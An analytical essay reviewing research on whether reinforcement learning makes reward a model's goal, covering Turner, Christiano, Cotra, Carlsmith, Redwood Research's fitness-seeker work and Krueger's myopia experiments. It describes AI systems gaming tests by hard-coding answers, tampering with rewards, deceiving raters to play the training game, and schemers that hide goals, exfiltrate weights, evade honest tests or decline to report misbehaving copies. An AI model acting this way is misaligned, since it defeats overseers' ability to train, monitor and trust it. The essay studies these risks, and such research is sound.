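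### Why Turner expects other goals to form first

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Most of those thoughts were probably about the world, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that kind of thought instead, and the person would have become slightly more of a reward optimiser.

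A similar robot learns to put litter in a bin because an engineer presses a reward button each time it does. Eventually the robot understands what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press the button, since training has strengthened its decisions about litter, not about the button. A robot that wants the litter gone has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would teach the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up. In a footnote, Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still want control of the button to protect its values from unwanted changes, which would be a way of seeking power rather than reward.

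A robot that pressed its reward button by accident early in training would learn to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to reach the policy with the highest reward. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of how much reward can follow from each state and repeatedly passes these values back to the states that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world would be very rewarding, its value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to get it. Turner replies that the conditions for such proofs do not hold in the real world. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once, as such proofs can require, would soon destroy itself.

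Another argument against Turner is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should select those that aim at reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for policies that aim at anything that always accompanies reward, such as the colour red in Hubinger's maze. He is right that selection alone does not favour policies that aim at reward, but it does not favour policies that pursue the task either. His prediction therefore rests on his account of which motives form first.

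### When aiming at reward scores better

The tie disappears if task completion and reward sometimes differ. Paul Christiano, who has worked on training language models from human feedback, made this objection in reply to Turner. He argued that they will differ unless designers take extraordinary care over the reward. Once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than one that tries to do the task, so Christiano expects gradient descent to favour it over time.

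Suppose a coding agent trains on 100 faulty programs, and four of the test suites check for the wrong output. An agent that repairs every program properly passes 96 suites, while one that works out what each suite will accept passes all 100. This gives gradient descent a small difference to act on. But training that stops slightly short of the best score can leave the lower-scoring policy in place, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed for wrong goals in mazes.

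Turner responded that a network learns about the things it has to deal with. To get through a maze, it has to tell exits from walls, so training builds features for both. It does not have to represent the memory location that stores the reward, even if the stored number correlates perfectly with success. This is a good reason to doubt that a maze-solving network will learn to make the stored number its goal. It is a weaker reply to Christiano about the coding agent, which could get all its extra marks by predicting the tests, without representing a stored number.

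Turner also described an agent that has come to value raspberries, which bring a reward of 1, and is then offered a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would retrain it to seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, so training never reinforces the better-rewarded choice. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward, and that existing planning systems would take the blueberry. Whether the agent enters the maze depends on whether it ranks its plans by predicted reward or by raspberries. Turner's example assumes that it ranks them by raspberries, so it shows how such an agent could keep its goal during training but not how likely training is to produce one.

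Turner's 2022 essay considers how training on varied tasks might teach an agent to seek reward. An agent that trains on mazes and sonnets strengthens its maze habits only in mazes and its verse habits only when writing. A habit of working out what brings reward would help with both, so every task could strengthen it. Turner answered that the same tasks select just as strongly for agents that simply do what earns reward, but added that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. The consideration now looks more important than it did then, because today's language models go through this kind of broad training, often with imperfect graders.

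Both sides use human behaviour as evidence, with little success. Turner points out that people usually care more about things like their dogs than about stimulating their reward circuits. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a neuroscientist who had worked on dopamine replied that people do optimise for reward but do it badly. The neuroscientist argued that people refuse a machine offering a lifetime of simulated bliss partly because they vividly imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind, and that a smarter agent would estimate its future rewards more accurately. In his footnotes, Turner says he thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. This complicates his case because it resembles a reward optimiser's choice, though he doubts that pleasure and the brain's learning signal are the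 same thing.

### Systems that search over reward

Turner added a note in September 2023 to say that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting". A *model-free* algorithm adjusts what the policy does without using a model of the environment to predict consequences, whereas a *model-based* system uses such predictions to choose actions.

Nobody disputes that some model-based systems target reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computable account of its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward but thinks it has no practical relevance to alignment, because he knows of no real training method that leads towards it.

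The LessWrong discussion gives a more practical example, best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, a reward model scores them and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system as a whole optimises the reward model's score, whether or not the language model inside it does.

Turner and the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves, using a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. As it searches, it follows the move with the highest value of

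$$Q(s, a) + u(s, a)$$

where Q is the average value of the positions it has examined beyond move a, and u is a bonus that encourages exploration. Turner denies that reward is the target of the complete system. The search relies mostly on learned estimates, he argues, and these might track something that went along with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. Gwern replies that a longer search corrects the estimates, because more of its branches reach the end of the game and return the true result. Go programs of this type will give up territory when they are ahead to make their win more certain, since their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

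Gwern's evidence makes it hard to believe that such programs care about territory or captures. It cannot show whether they pursue winning or the number that records a win, because in Go a program can't get one without the other.

### Whether training and selection produce planners

Gwern also argued, in the LessWrong discussion, that the essay's conclusion fails even if it is limited to model-free algorithms, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans. Gwern's example is a pair of networks that play a game with two arms, only one of which gives a reward. The first receives no input and learns to choose left. If the engineers stop training and swap the arms, it keeps choosing left, much as the robot keeps picking up cans. The second has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After the swap, it loses perhaps five times and then changes arms, even though its weights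 are frozen. The networks in RL² adapt similarly.

Gwern concludes that a training algorithm with no concept of an environment has produced a policy for which reward *is* the target. The example does show that we can't infer that a policy doesn't plan from the fact that its training algorithm doesn't. But a quick change of arms is weaker evidence that the network is planning. Gwern points out that engineers could replace the network with a one-line rule that repeats the last choice if past rewards add up to enough and otherwise switches. The rule would respond to reward without modelling anything. The game also has no task apart from collecting reward, so it cannot test whether the policy would make the choice that defines Turner's reward optimiser.

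Another exchange on LessWrong extended the dispute to outer loops. Its example was 100 AI systems, each rewarded for the number of stamps it collects each day. Gradient descent updates each system's weights every 10 days. Every 50 days, an outer loop replaces the 50 worst performers with copies of the 50 best. As with RL², scoring over a longer period can favour systems that give up stamps today to get more later.

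A commenter called faul_sname agreed that the surviving systems might not be myopic, but doubted that they would be stamp *maximisers*. faul_sname thought they would repeat the kinds of behaviour that had led to stamps in the past. Gwern answered that a planner would outperform them, because it can foresee when an old habit will stop working, while a system that relies on habit has to lose stamps before it learns this.

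In response, faul_sname listed three conditions for the planner to outperform policies that do not plan. Its predictions must be very accurate, or the plan it rates highest may be the one it overrates most. Nothing in the environment can be exploiting its mistakes, and faul_sname said that even Go programs have exploitable weaknesses. Finally, there must be no policy without planning that is easier to find and collects more stamps with the same computing power. Gwern thought these objections applied at least as strongly to policies that do not plan, and noted that the strongest Go programs do plan. Gwern also quoted an earlier remark in which Turner had agreed that some algorithms optimise reward. Turner objected that the remark was about two particular algorithms. He said that his lesson still applied to the stamp collectors, and that reward would be a system's target only if most of its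 "optimization power" came from explicit search on an explicit reward.

The participants used the same words for different things. To faul_sname, "model-free" meant a network of learned reactions, which might still contain some internal picture of its surroundings. Gwern considered a system model-based if it could adjust quickly to new information, whatever algorithm had trained it. Gwern and Turner also disagreed about what counts as "optimising reward". For gwern, it was enough that a system planned skilfully to get more of whatever earns reward. Turner meant pursuing the reward signal itself, so a stamp collector that plans brilliantly would qualify only if it preferred a higher count to more actual stamps.

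Gwern's argument gives good reason to expect an outer loop to favour planners where conditions keep changing and planning doesn't take too much compute. It gives much less reason to expect those planners to care about the count, because as long as the count is accurate, the outer loop ranks a planner that wants stamps equally with one that wants a high count. An inaccurate count would make the outer loop rank them differently, as the faulty tests did for the coding agent.

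Researchers also apply selection pressure from outside the training process when they compare many training methods and keep those that earn the most reward. According to a comment quoted in *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities researchers*, this pressure is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

### Reward hacking and the 2025 sequel

When language models began to cheat on coding tasks, people asked Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout, whether this refuted his essay. In a December 2025 sequel, he answered that it did not, because "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In *reward optimisation*, a model tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to return the largest possible value. In *specification gaming*, as Turner uses the term, a model scores well by an unintended route, such as hard-coding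 the answers to tests. Turner considers almost everything seen so far to be specification gaming, and he says his essay was not about that.

Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. This only partly supports the prediction, because tampering is just one way to optimise reward. He acknowledges that a model could also choose ordinary actions because they maximise reward, and that nobody has a reliable test for this. Even if a model writes "To get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying how AIs reason in its training text. It may also pursue reward only as a means to something else.

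Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, before it had learned about reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. That text also contains the stereotype that clever AIs crave reward, which the models might act out. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

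Turner set out what a published result would have to show to prove him wrong. The model would have to choose more reward without completing the task over less reward with the task completed, in more than 70% of cases and across varied tasks. Standard training would have to produce this behaviour without instructions to behave this way or demonstrations of it, and the model would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The last condition is stricter than the 2022 definition. Suppose the tests for a program are faulty, and a coding agent can either repair the program and fail them or hard-code the answers and pass. An agent that reliably hard-coded the answers would be choosing reward without the completed task. It would appear to meet the 2022 definition but not the 2025 conditions, so the essay was not as clearly separate from specification gaming as Turner now says.

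Readers raised related objections under the forum version, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. One argued that models like o3 already optimise for reward in a weak sense. In this reader's view, they do strange new things that training never directly rewarded, provided these fit what they treat as solving the task, which is closer to the reward than to what people intended. The reader did not expect o3 to short-circuit its own reward, but thought that stronger versions of this tendency would be dangerous for much the same reasons. METR found that many of o3's attempts at reward hacking failed. This is consistent with a model trying new ideas, but a habit carried over to the wrong task would also fail.

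Another reader asked why the distinction matters, since a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. The reply was that developers who expected a true reward optimiser would worry less about inner alignment and more about protecting the reward function. Models that keep learning after release might also still have a signal to overwrite. Readers disagreed about how plausible a true reward optimiser is. One compared it to people who spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes. Another found it quite natural, because many people would probably stimulate their own reward circuits if they could do it reliably, as drug addiction suggests.

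The hardest case for Turner's distinction between specification gaming and reward tampering was a model that was supposed to make a function run quickly but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Somebody suggested treating the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. But a model that controls every input also controls the reward, even if it never touches the reward function. Whether its behaviour counts as tampering then depends on where the engineers happened to draw the boundary between the reward function and its inputs.

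Turner's conditions also do not cover a model that works out what its grader rewards and produces it, but never interferes with the grader. OpenAI would call that model reward-seeking. Finding such a model would support Christiano's argument about what training favours without contradicting Turner's prediction.

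## The view that selection favours policies that pursue their own selection

Some AI safety researchers try to predict a policy's motives by asking which ones would help themselves survive training. Training tends to strengthen motives that produce high-scoring behaviour. On this view, a desire for reward could survive, but so could a hidden long-term goal or a set of narrow habits.

### Playing the training game

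Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* made an early version of the argument in 2022. It imagines a company that trains one very capable model on many kinds of task, with much of the reward coming from human ratings. The company penalises any bad behaviour it notices but takes no special precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra assumes the model learns to plan creatively and do scientific research. It would then also have *situational awareness*, meaning it would understand that it is a machine learning model, how its training works and what its raters are like. Cotra compares the model to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking.

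Such a model could earn more reward by telling its raters what they want to hear when they are wrong. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained a model in the 1400s, and the model had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have scored better by hiding this. Cotra calls this *playing the training game*. The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to whoever scores it, and knowingly disregards their intentions when following them would reduce its reward. More thoughtful raters would change which tricks work. But honesty would at best earn as much reward as gaming, and only if training never gave the model a chance to see that dishonesty can earn more.

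Cotra left open whether the model would want reward. A model that wanted to help people would also sometimes have to mislead its raters to keep its score up. In the lab it would behave just like a model that wanted reward, or one that wanted something no human would recognise. Cotra thought the model's motive would depend on the built-in biases of neural networks and gradient descent, and saw little reason to expect those biases to favour a benevolent one.

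*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes four motives that could produce a high score. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A *training saint* wants the coins. A model with a misgeneralised goal wants something that nearly always comes with them, as the agents in the CoinRun experiments did. Only the other two types play the training game. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants the reward itself, and a *schemer* collects coins because scoring well now will help it, or other AIs, to gain power later.

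In the usual story, a schemer is the deceptively aligned policy described earlier, which behaves as training rewards in order to protect its goal. A model could reason this way whether its goal was to have paperclips, staples or happiness for all time. Carlsmith considers a goal-directed, situationally aware model, somewhat more capable than a human, that developers train by standard methods on long, varied tasks. He gives about a 25% probability that such a model would be performing well in substantial part to gain power.

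Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that scheming would work. Training keeps adjusting the weights while the model pretends to cooperate, so its goal may change anyway. It may never get a chance to use its power. A schemer also has to work out why a good score serves its goal, and this extra reasoning may lower its performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the more basic premise that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to seek power, and argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of it strong enough to support the fear of power-seeking AI. If Thorstad is right, fewer goals may lead to scheming than Carlsmith supposes, though this would not make reward-seeking any less likely.

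### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put these possibilities into a single causal graph. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from a *cognitive pattern*, which is any computation inside an AI that affects its actions. For example, a pattern might make a robot reach for litter when it sees some. A pattern's *influence* is how much it affects what the AI does, and a pattern is selected when its influence grows. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. This definition describes behaviour, and Mallen and Shlegeris do not claim that the network has separate parts for beliefs and goals.

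Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a reward model's rating. The causal chain goes like this:

1. A cognitive pattern makes some action more likely, such as hard-coding the answer that a faulty test expects.
2. The action changes how many tests the program passes and how the reward model rates it.
3. Those two numbers add up to the reward.
4. The training algorithm updates the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely, which strengthens the patterns behind them.
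5. The patterns that are strong when training ends guide the agent in deployment, when people give it useful work to do.
6. That work has further consequences, such as profits for the company or more power for the agent.

Step 4 makes the same simplification of the policy-gradient update that Turner later corrected in his own essay. If a habit and a wish for reward both favoured the action, the update could strengthen either.

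One can judge how strongly training favours a motive by finding the motive's goal on the graph and asking whether pursuing that goal skilfully would also increase the motive's influence in deployment. Suppose an agent wants a high reward number in the company's log files. If the best it can do is pass more tests, it raises both the logged number and the reward that training uses, so the motive grows stronger. If it can edit the log directly, the edit leaves the training reward unchanged and the motive gains nothing. How well this motive survives therefore depends on what the agent can do.

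### Three routes to the same score

An agent that wants only to pass correct tests misses the points it could get by passing faulty ones. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that would lead an agent to get those points too.

*Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers are fitness-seekers because, in this simple graph, reward alone determines which patterns gain influence.

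*Schemers* want something that influence in deployment would bring about, such as paperclips decades from now. They pursue a high score as a means to that end, so in training they can behave exactly as fitness-seekers do. They may still lose some influence, because their long-term goal sometimes gives them reason to take risks. A schemer might try to copy its weights out of the company's computers, or rebel during a test that it mistakes for a real opportunity, and training could then remove whatever led it to do so.

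The remaining possibility is a *kludge*, a mixture of narrow motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. One might push the agent to pass tests, even faulty ones, and another to please the reward model. Some need not involve goals, such as a rule that every opening bracket should have a closing one. Each motive has to match the reward only when it is active. If developers use just a few kinds of reward function, one motive for each might be enough. This outcome is the closest to Turner's thesis that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal.

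Kludges do worse on unfamiliar training tasks. The agent has no suitable habit yet, but it may already know what would score well. If it generally wants to score well, it can use that knowledge immediately, so each new kind of task can strengthen that motivation. This favours fitness-seekers more when training is more varied, and Mallen and Shlegeris think it may not be varied enough.

When the reward is flawed, a model with the motives that developers intend usually earns less than the maximum reward. Developers can fix the reward, or they can change the training instructions to match what it favours, so that a model can earn full reward while following its instructions. The second technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Another proposal is to score an agent's steps instead of its results. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this does not select against schemers, which would produce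 whatever steps the raters approve of.

### A worked illustration

Mallen and Shlegeris give no equation, but they compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. The simplest rule of that form has each update multiply a pattern's odds by e^(ηΔR). Here ΔR is how much more reward the pattern earns than its rival, and η is the strength of the update. If p₀ is the pattern's share of influence at the start and pₙ its share after n updates, then

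$$\frac{p_n}{1 - p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}\, e^{n\eta\Delta R}$$

Suppose ΔR = 0.2, η = 1, and the pattern starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Twenty updates multiply the odds by e⁴, or about 54.6, which brings them to about 6.1 to 1 and raises the pattern's share to about 86%.

Real training can be slower than this. If the litter-collecting robot were trained with the average policy-gradient update, a learning rate of 1 and the same difference in reward, the same rise would take about 114 updates.

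If two motives produce identical behaviour, ΔR = 0. Each update then multiplies the odds by 1, so their odds depend only on the network's starting bias. The table applies the rule to four motives with invented starting shares. The three unintended motives earn equal reward, 0.2 more than the intended one.

| Motive | Share at the start | Share after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the developers intended | 59% | 3% |
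| A kludge of narrow habits | 30% | 71% |
| Reward-seeking | 10% | 24% |
| Scheming | 1% | 2% |

Training has nearly eliminated the intended motive, but the kludge is still three times as strong as reward-seeking and thirty times as strong as scheming, as it was at the start. More training would not change those ratios.

The starting share also matters when rewards differ, because training has a limited number of updates. A pattern that begins at one in ten thousand would reach only about 0.5% after 20 updates, and one that begins at zero would stay at zero. Mallen and Shlegeris think something like this happens now, and that many models finish training without learning certain reward hacks that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried them. They therefore do not expect even dangerously capable AIs to have perfectly fit motives.

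### Mallen's types of fitness-seeker

Mallen developed the idea in January 2026, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. The essay argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are its close relatives, because they are equally simple goals and do not rely on a long-term plan. It describes three main types, as idealised cases with blurry boundaries.

A **reward-on-the-episode seeker** wants a high reward for the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so it can be shorter than one conversation. If developers score an agent once for its program and again for honestly reporting whether it cheated, the report is a separate episode. The agent might cheat to get the first reward and then confess to get the second.

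In theory, developers could expose this agent with an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer it a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in a sealed-off setting. It should accept, even if it knows they will then retrain it, because later episodes don't matter to it. In practice it may not believe the offer, especially if developers have trained earlier versions on such tests. The same narrow concern should make it a fairly reliable monitor of its own copies, since it can earn reward by reporting them and gains nothing if their attacks succeed. This monitoring could fail if a copy's attack was too subtle for developers to recognise even after a report.

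A **return-on-the-action seeker** pursues only whatever reinforces its present action. In basic policy-gradient training, this is the discounted return from that action onward. Language model developers often give a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case, every action has the same return, and this agent behaves exactly like the previous one.

An agent that seeks the largest total reward for the episode and one that seeks the return on each action can choose differently when rewards arrive at several points. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 now, another brings nothing now and 1.5 at the next step, and the discount factor is 0.5. The first agent would wait for the 1.5. The second would compare 1 with 0.75 and take the reward now. Mallen thinks the second kind of agent might be safer, because it would be nearly impossible to seize power with one action. This safety could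 easily fail, because once an action gained control of the reward system, it would be easy to reward the earlier actions that had helped.

A **deployment influence-seeker** wants its own cognitive patterns to guide the AI's work in deployment, and will give up reward to achieve this. It would refuse the bribe in an honest test, because accepting could lead developers to remove it. As a monitor, it might not report a misbehaving copy, for fear that developers would withdraw the whole model.

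Ordinary training might directly favour policies that pursue their own selection. Some algorithms limit how far one update can change the probability of an action. Beyond that limit, extra reward adds no influence on training, so an agent that took large risks for a huge reward would gain less influence than one that pursued influence itself.

An influence-seeker can look very much like a schemer. For Mallen, the main difference is that an influence-seeker cares about getting through the current round of selection or the current deployment, while a schemer plans decades ahead. This difference may not last, because an influence-seeker that has secured its place has little left to gain in the short term, so any slight concern for the more distant future could begin to guide its decisions.

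Real agents would probably have mixed motives. Mallen expects that a small wish for long-term power would rarely change the result of an honest test, because the immediate reward would outweigh it. The same wish could matter a great deal where acting on it barely reduces the reward, for example if the agent could sabotage a later model's training without anyone noticing.

### Counting arguments and the starting bias

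When several motives earn equal reward, predicting which one training will produce requires some account of the starting bias. Mallen and Shlegeris list several possible contributions to it. One is pretraining on human text, which still strongly affects how models behave after reinforcement learning. Others are the biases towards simplicity and speed that Hubinger and colleagues discussed. Simplicity would favour the single goals of fitness-seekers and schemers over many separate habits, while speed would favour habits over both, and fitness-seekers over schemers. Training might also erode a schemer's reason for wanting a high score, because that reason never changes what the agent does in training. The agent would then become a fitness-seeker.

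They also mention a counting argument, that schemers should be likely because so many different long-term goals lead to scheming. One reader replied that such arguments are invalid without an account of which networks training tends to find. Carlsmith had raised a similar worry. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, but people build cars easily because they don't arrange the parts at random. Similarly, a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is weak evidence about where Bob ate, since he may prefer Mexican food.

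Carlsmith therefore argues more loosely that many routes lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them all. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal", and it can't support a precise probability. The objection to strict counting seems right, as did the same objection to Hubinger's count of the wrong goals that fit the training data.

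Training can also overcome very long odds. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other kind. If each step of gradient descent could rule out half the remaining goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to reach a non-schemer. Under the odds rule above, if non-schemers earned 0.2 more reward, it would take 347 updates to make the odds even. Both calculations assume that training favours non-schemers by some margin, because at an exact tie no number of updates would help. Carlsmith mainly hopes this margin will come from the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning, which developers might increase by putting models under time pressure.

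*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one possible explanation of the starting bias. It proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the motives that start with an advantage are those of characters in human writing, and counting all possible goals is a poor way to predict them. A single-minded wish for paperclips would then be less likely at the start, but schemers would still be possible, since human writing includes many ambitious, deceptive characters.

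### Reflection and changes after training

The forum commenter habryka praised the model but said that it leaves out reflection, which he expected to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. An agent that can examine its own motives may replace them with ones that training did not strengthen. Mallen later agreed that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motives, and said the model was most useful in the short to medium term.

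Fitness-seeking may be especially unstable under reflection. "Reward on this episode" is a clear enough aim on a coding task, but it gives little guidance to an agent with complete control of its own reward. An agent also has a reason to preserve its long-term goals that it doesn't have for preserving a wish for reward in the present episode. If an agent had a little of each motivation, the long-term goal might come to dominate once the agent started thinking about what it wanted.

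Motives could also spread between copies of a model. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen describes how one copy might adopt an ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it on through shared memory. As a precedent, Mallen cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. That case shows an odd trait spreading among copies, but it doesn't show that a long-term plan could spread the same way.

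Mallen and Shlegeris sketch a version of the graph that adds memory as another route to influence, though they call current discussion of these processes quite speculative. The order of events in training is harder to include. Suppose an agent tries a crude reward hack early on, is penalised, and never tries that kind of hack again, although a subtler version would have earned reward. Its final motives then depend on an accident, and a graph of what earns reward would predict them wrongly. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if training often works like this, their model won't be much help.

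### Whether the family is too broad

The definition of a motivation is loose enough to fit any AI, because one can always say that the AI seeks, in each situation, to perform the action it in fact performs. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge this in a footnote and consider it an advantage, because it lets them treat goals and habits within one framework. The definition is reasonable for describing an agent, but anyone using it to predict behaviour must name the motive before seeing the new behaviour, or else every result will confirm the model.

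"Fitness-seeker" is a narrower term, but its definition is still imprecise. A fitness-seeker must be motivated by influence in deployment or by something causally close to it, where "close" means that few steps lie between the two and that the cause explains much of what gets selected. Mallen excludes a rote habit of hard-coding answers to faulty tests, but allows that a vague sense of scoring well could count as a form of reward-seeking.

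This makes the evidence from current models hard to interpret. Mallen writes in a May 2026 essay that their misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, and gives examples such as hard-coding test cases, training on test data and playing down problems. A kludge of habits could produce all of these. Mallen also grants that the models may do some careless work because training never taught them to do well on tasks that are hard to check.

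Mallen keeps the family broad for a practical reason. A developer who worried only about reward-seekers might run honest tests and retrain or discard every model that took the bribe. A deployment influence-seeker would pass those tests, so the developer could end up selecting for the type of fitness-seeker that is hardest to detect.

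## Does an outer loop change behaviour when the reward stays the same?

The argument about fitness-seekers concerns capable models that understand how developers select them. Selection might also change the behaviour of policies that have no such understanding. Krueger and colleagues tested this by training very simple policies on the same reward, with and without an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues were concerned with *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by getting better at predicting clicks or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, and an accuracy score counts both equally. If the recommender trains on one click at a time, it gets no credit for readers who leave later, so training doesn't reinforce driving them away. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of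 incentive *hidden* because it exists but the learner would not learn to exploit it, even with unlimited training. An outer loop that measures later results might *reveal* the incentive.

### A game against one's past self

The main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. In this version a single agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

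| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating, but it puts the agent in the worse row for the next round, where both payoffs are 1 lower. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, while one that always defects loses 1/2.

The policy is a single number θ, which sets the probability p of defecting in the same way that the litter robot's weight set its probability of picking up a can. The policy receives no input, so it can't even respond to its own last move. The inner loop is REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the reward from the current round. If p stays constant, the average reward per round is

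$$(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{p}{2}$$

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated last round, the second is the reward lost by cooperating now, and the third is a constant deduction. The average is highest when p = 0. But the average inner update to θ is αp(1 − p)/2, which always increases p, so training on the immediate reward leads to the policy with the lowest long-run reward.

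Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner stays myopic when its designers want it to, since a myopic learner has no incentive to cause changes that increase its reward only later. A policy passes if it mostly defects rather than cooperates.

Without an outer loop, the policies almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which copies high-scoring policies over low-scoring ones during training. Each policy's score was its reward in the last round before the comparison. The reward table and the myopic inner loop did not change, yet policies in large populations often learned to cooperate.

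The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, with different numbers of rounds between comparisons. Cooperation emerged only with large enough populations and short enough intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative policies for the outer loop to copy. Short intervals let it copy them more often, before the inner loop has pushed them far towards defection. The inner loop changed the slowest learners very little each round, so the outer loop had little to counteract in them. Starting learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1. For a policy that defects half the time, the average update moves θ by 0.125 per round at the top of that range and by 0.00125 at the bottom.

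A second test used ordinary prediction instead of reinforcement learning. The learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero next time. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance from the next error. Standard training kept the guesses near zero. With population-based training, large populations often learned to guess above 0.5 for the second number.

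### Why the outer loop favoured cooperation

If several rounds pass between comparisons, a policy that has been cooperating earns 0 in the last round, while one that has been defecting earns −1/2. The outer loop therefore ranks the cooperator higher, even though it uses only the last round's reward.

Policies also learned to cooperate when the outer loop compared them after every round, which is harder to explain because defecting always earns a higher reward within a round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was responding to a correlation between rounds. A policy that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it usually gets the higher rewards that follow cooperation.

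Krueger and colleagues give an example with five policies and no inner loop. All five cooperate until one of them, policy A, starts defecting. After each round, the outer loop copies the highest-scoring policy over the lowest-scoring one. They describe the first two rounds, and the later rounds follow from the same rules.

| Round | Policy A | Policy B | The other three | What the copying does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
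| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Turns B into a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies B over A, with no effect |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Turns A into a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over A, with no effect |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Turns B into a cooperator |
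| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over B, with no effect |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No effect |

Defection spreads for one round, while a defector can still benefit from earlier cooperation. After that, the defectors score worst and the outer loop replaces them.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested two algorithms that each fit only one of them. The first used REINFORCE as the outer loop instead of population-based training, and adjusted the policy to raise its total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperating in all T rounds lowers total reward by T/2 but adds 1 in each round after the first, for a net loss of 1/2 when T = 1 and a net gain of 4 when T = 10. The policies cooperated only when T was greater than 1, so a longer horizon can produce the effect without copying between policies.

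The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which here kept a running average of the reward that followed each action. The agent chose the action with the higher average 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. It tended to repeat its last action, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −1/2. As a result, defecting might not have the higher average, even though it would always earn more than cooperating in the same round.

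In three of the five runs in Krueger and colleagues' main results, the Q-learning agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. It failed in 10 of 30 runs overall, and the cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. In these runs, they started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of having lost 1/2 by defecting. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The control shows that correlation alone can lead an agent to cooperate despite myopic training, though perhaps only in unusual conditions.

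### Context swapping
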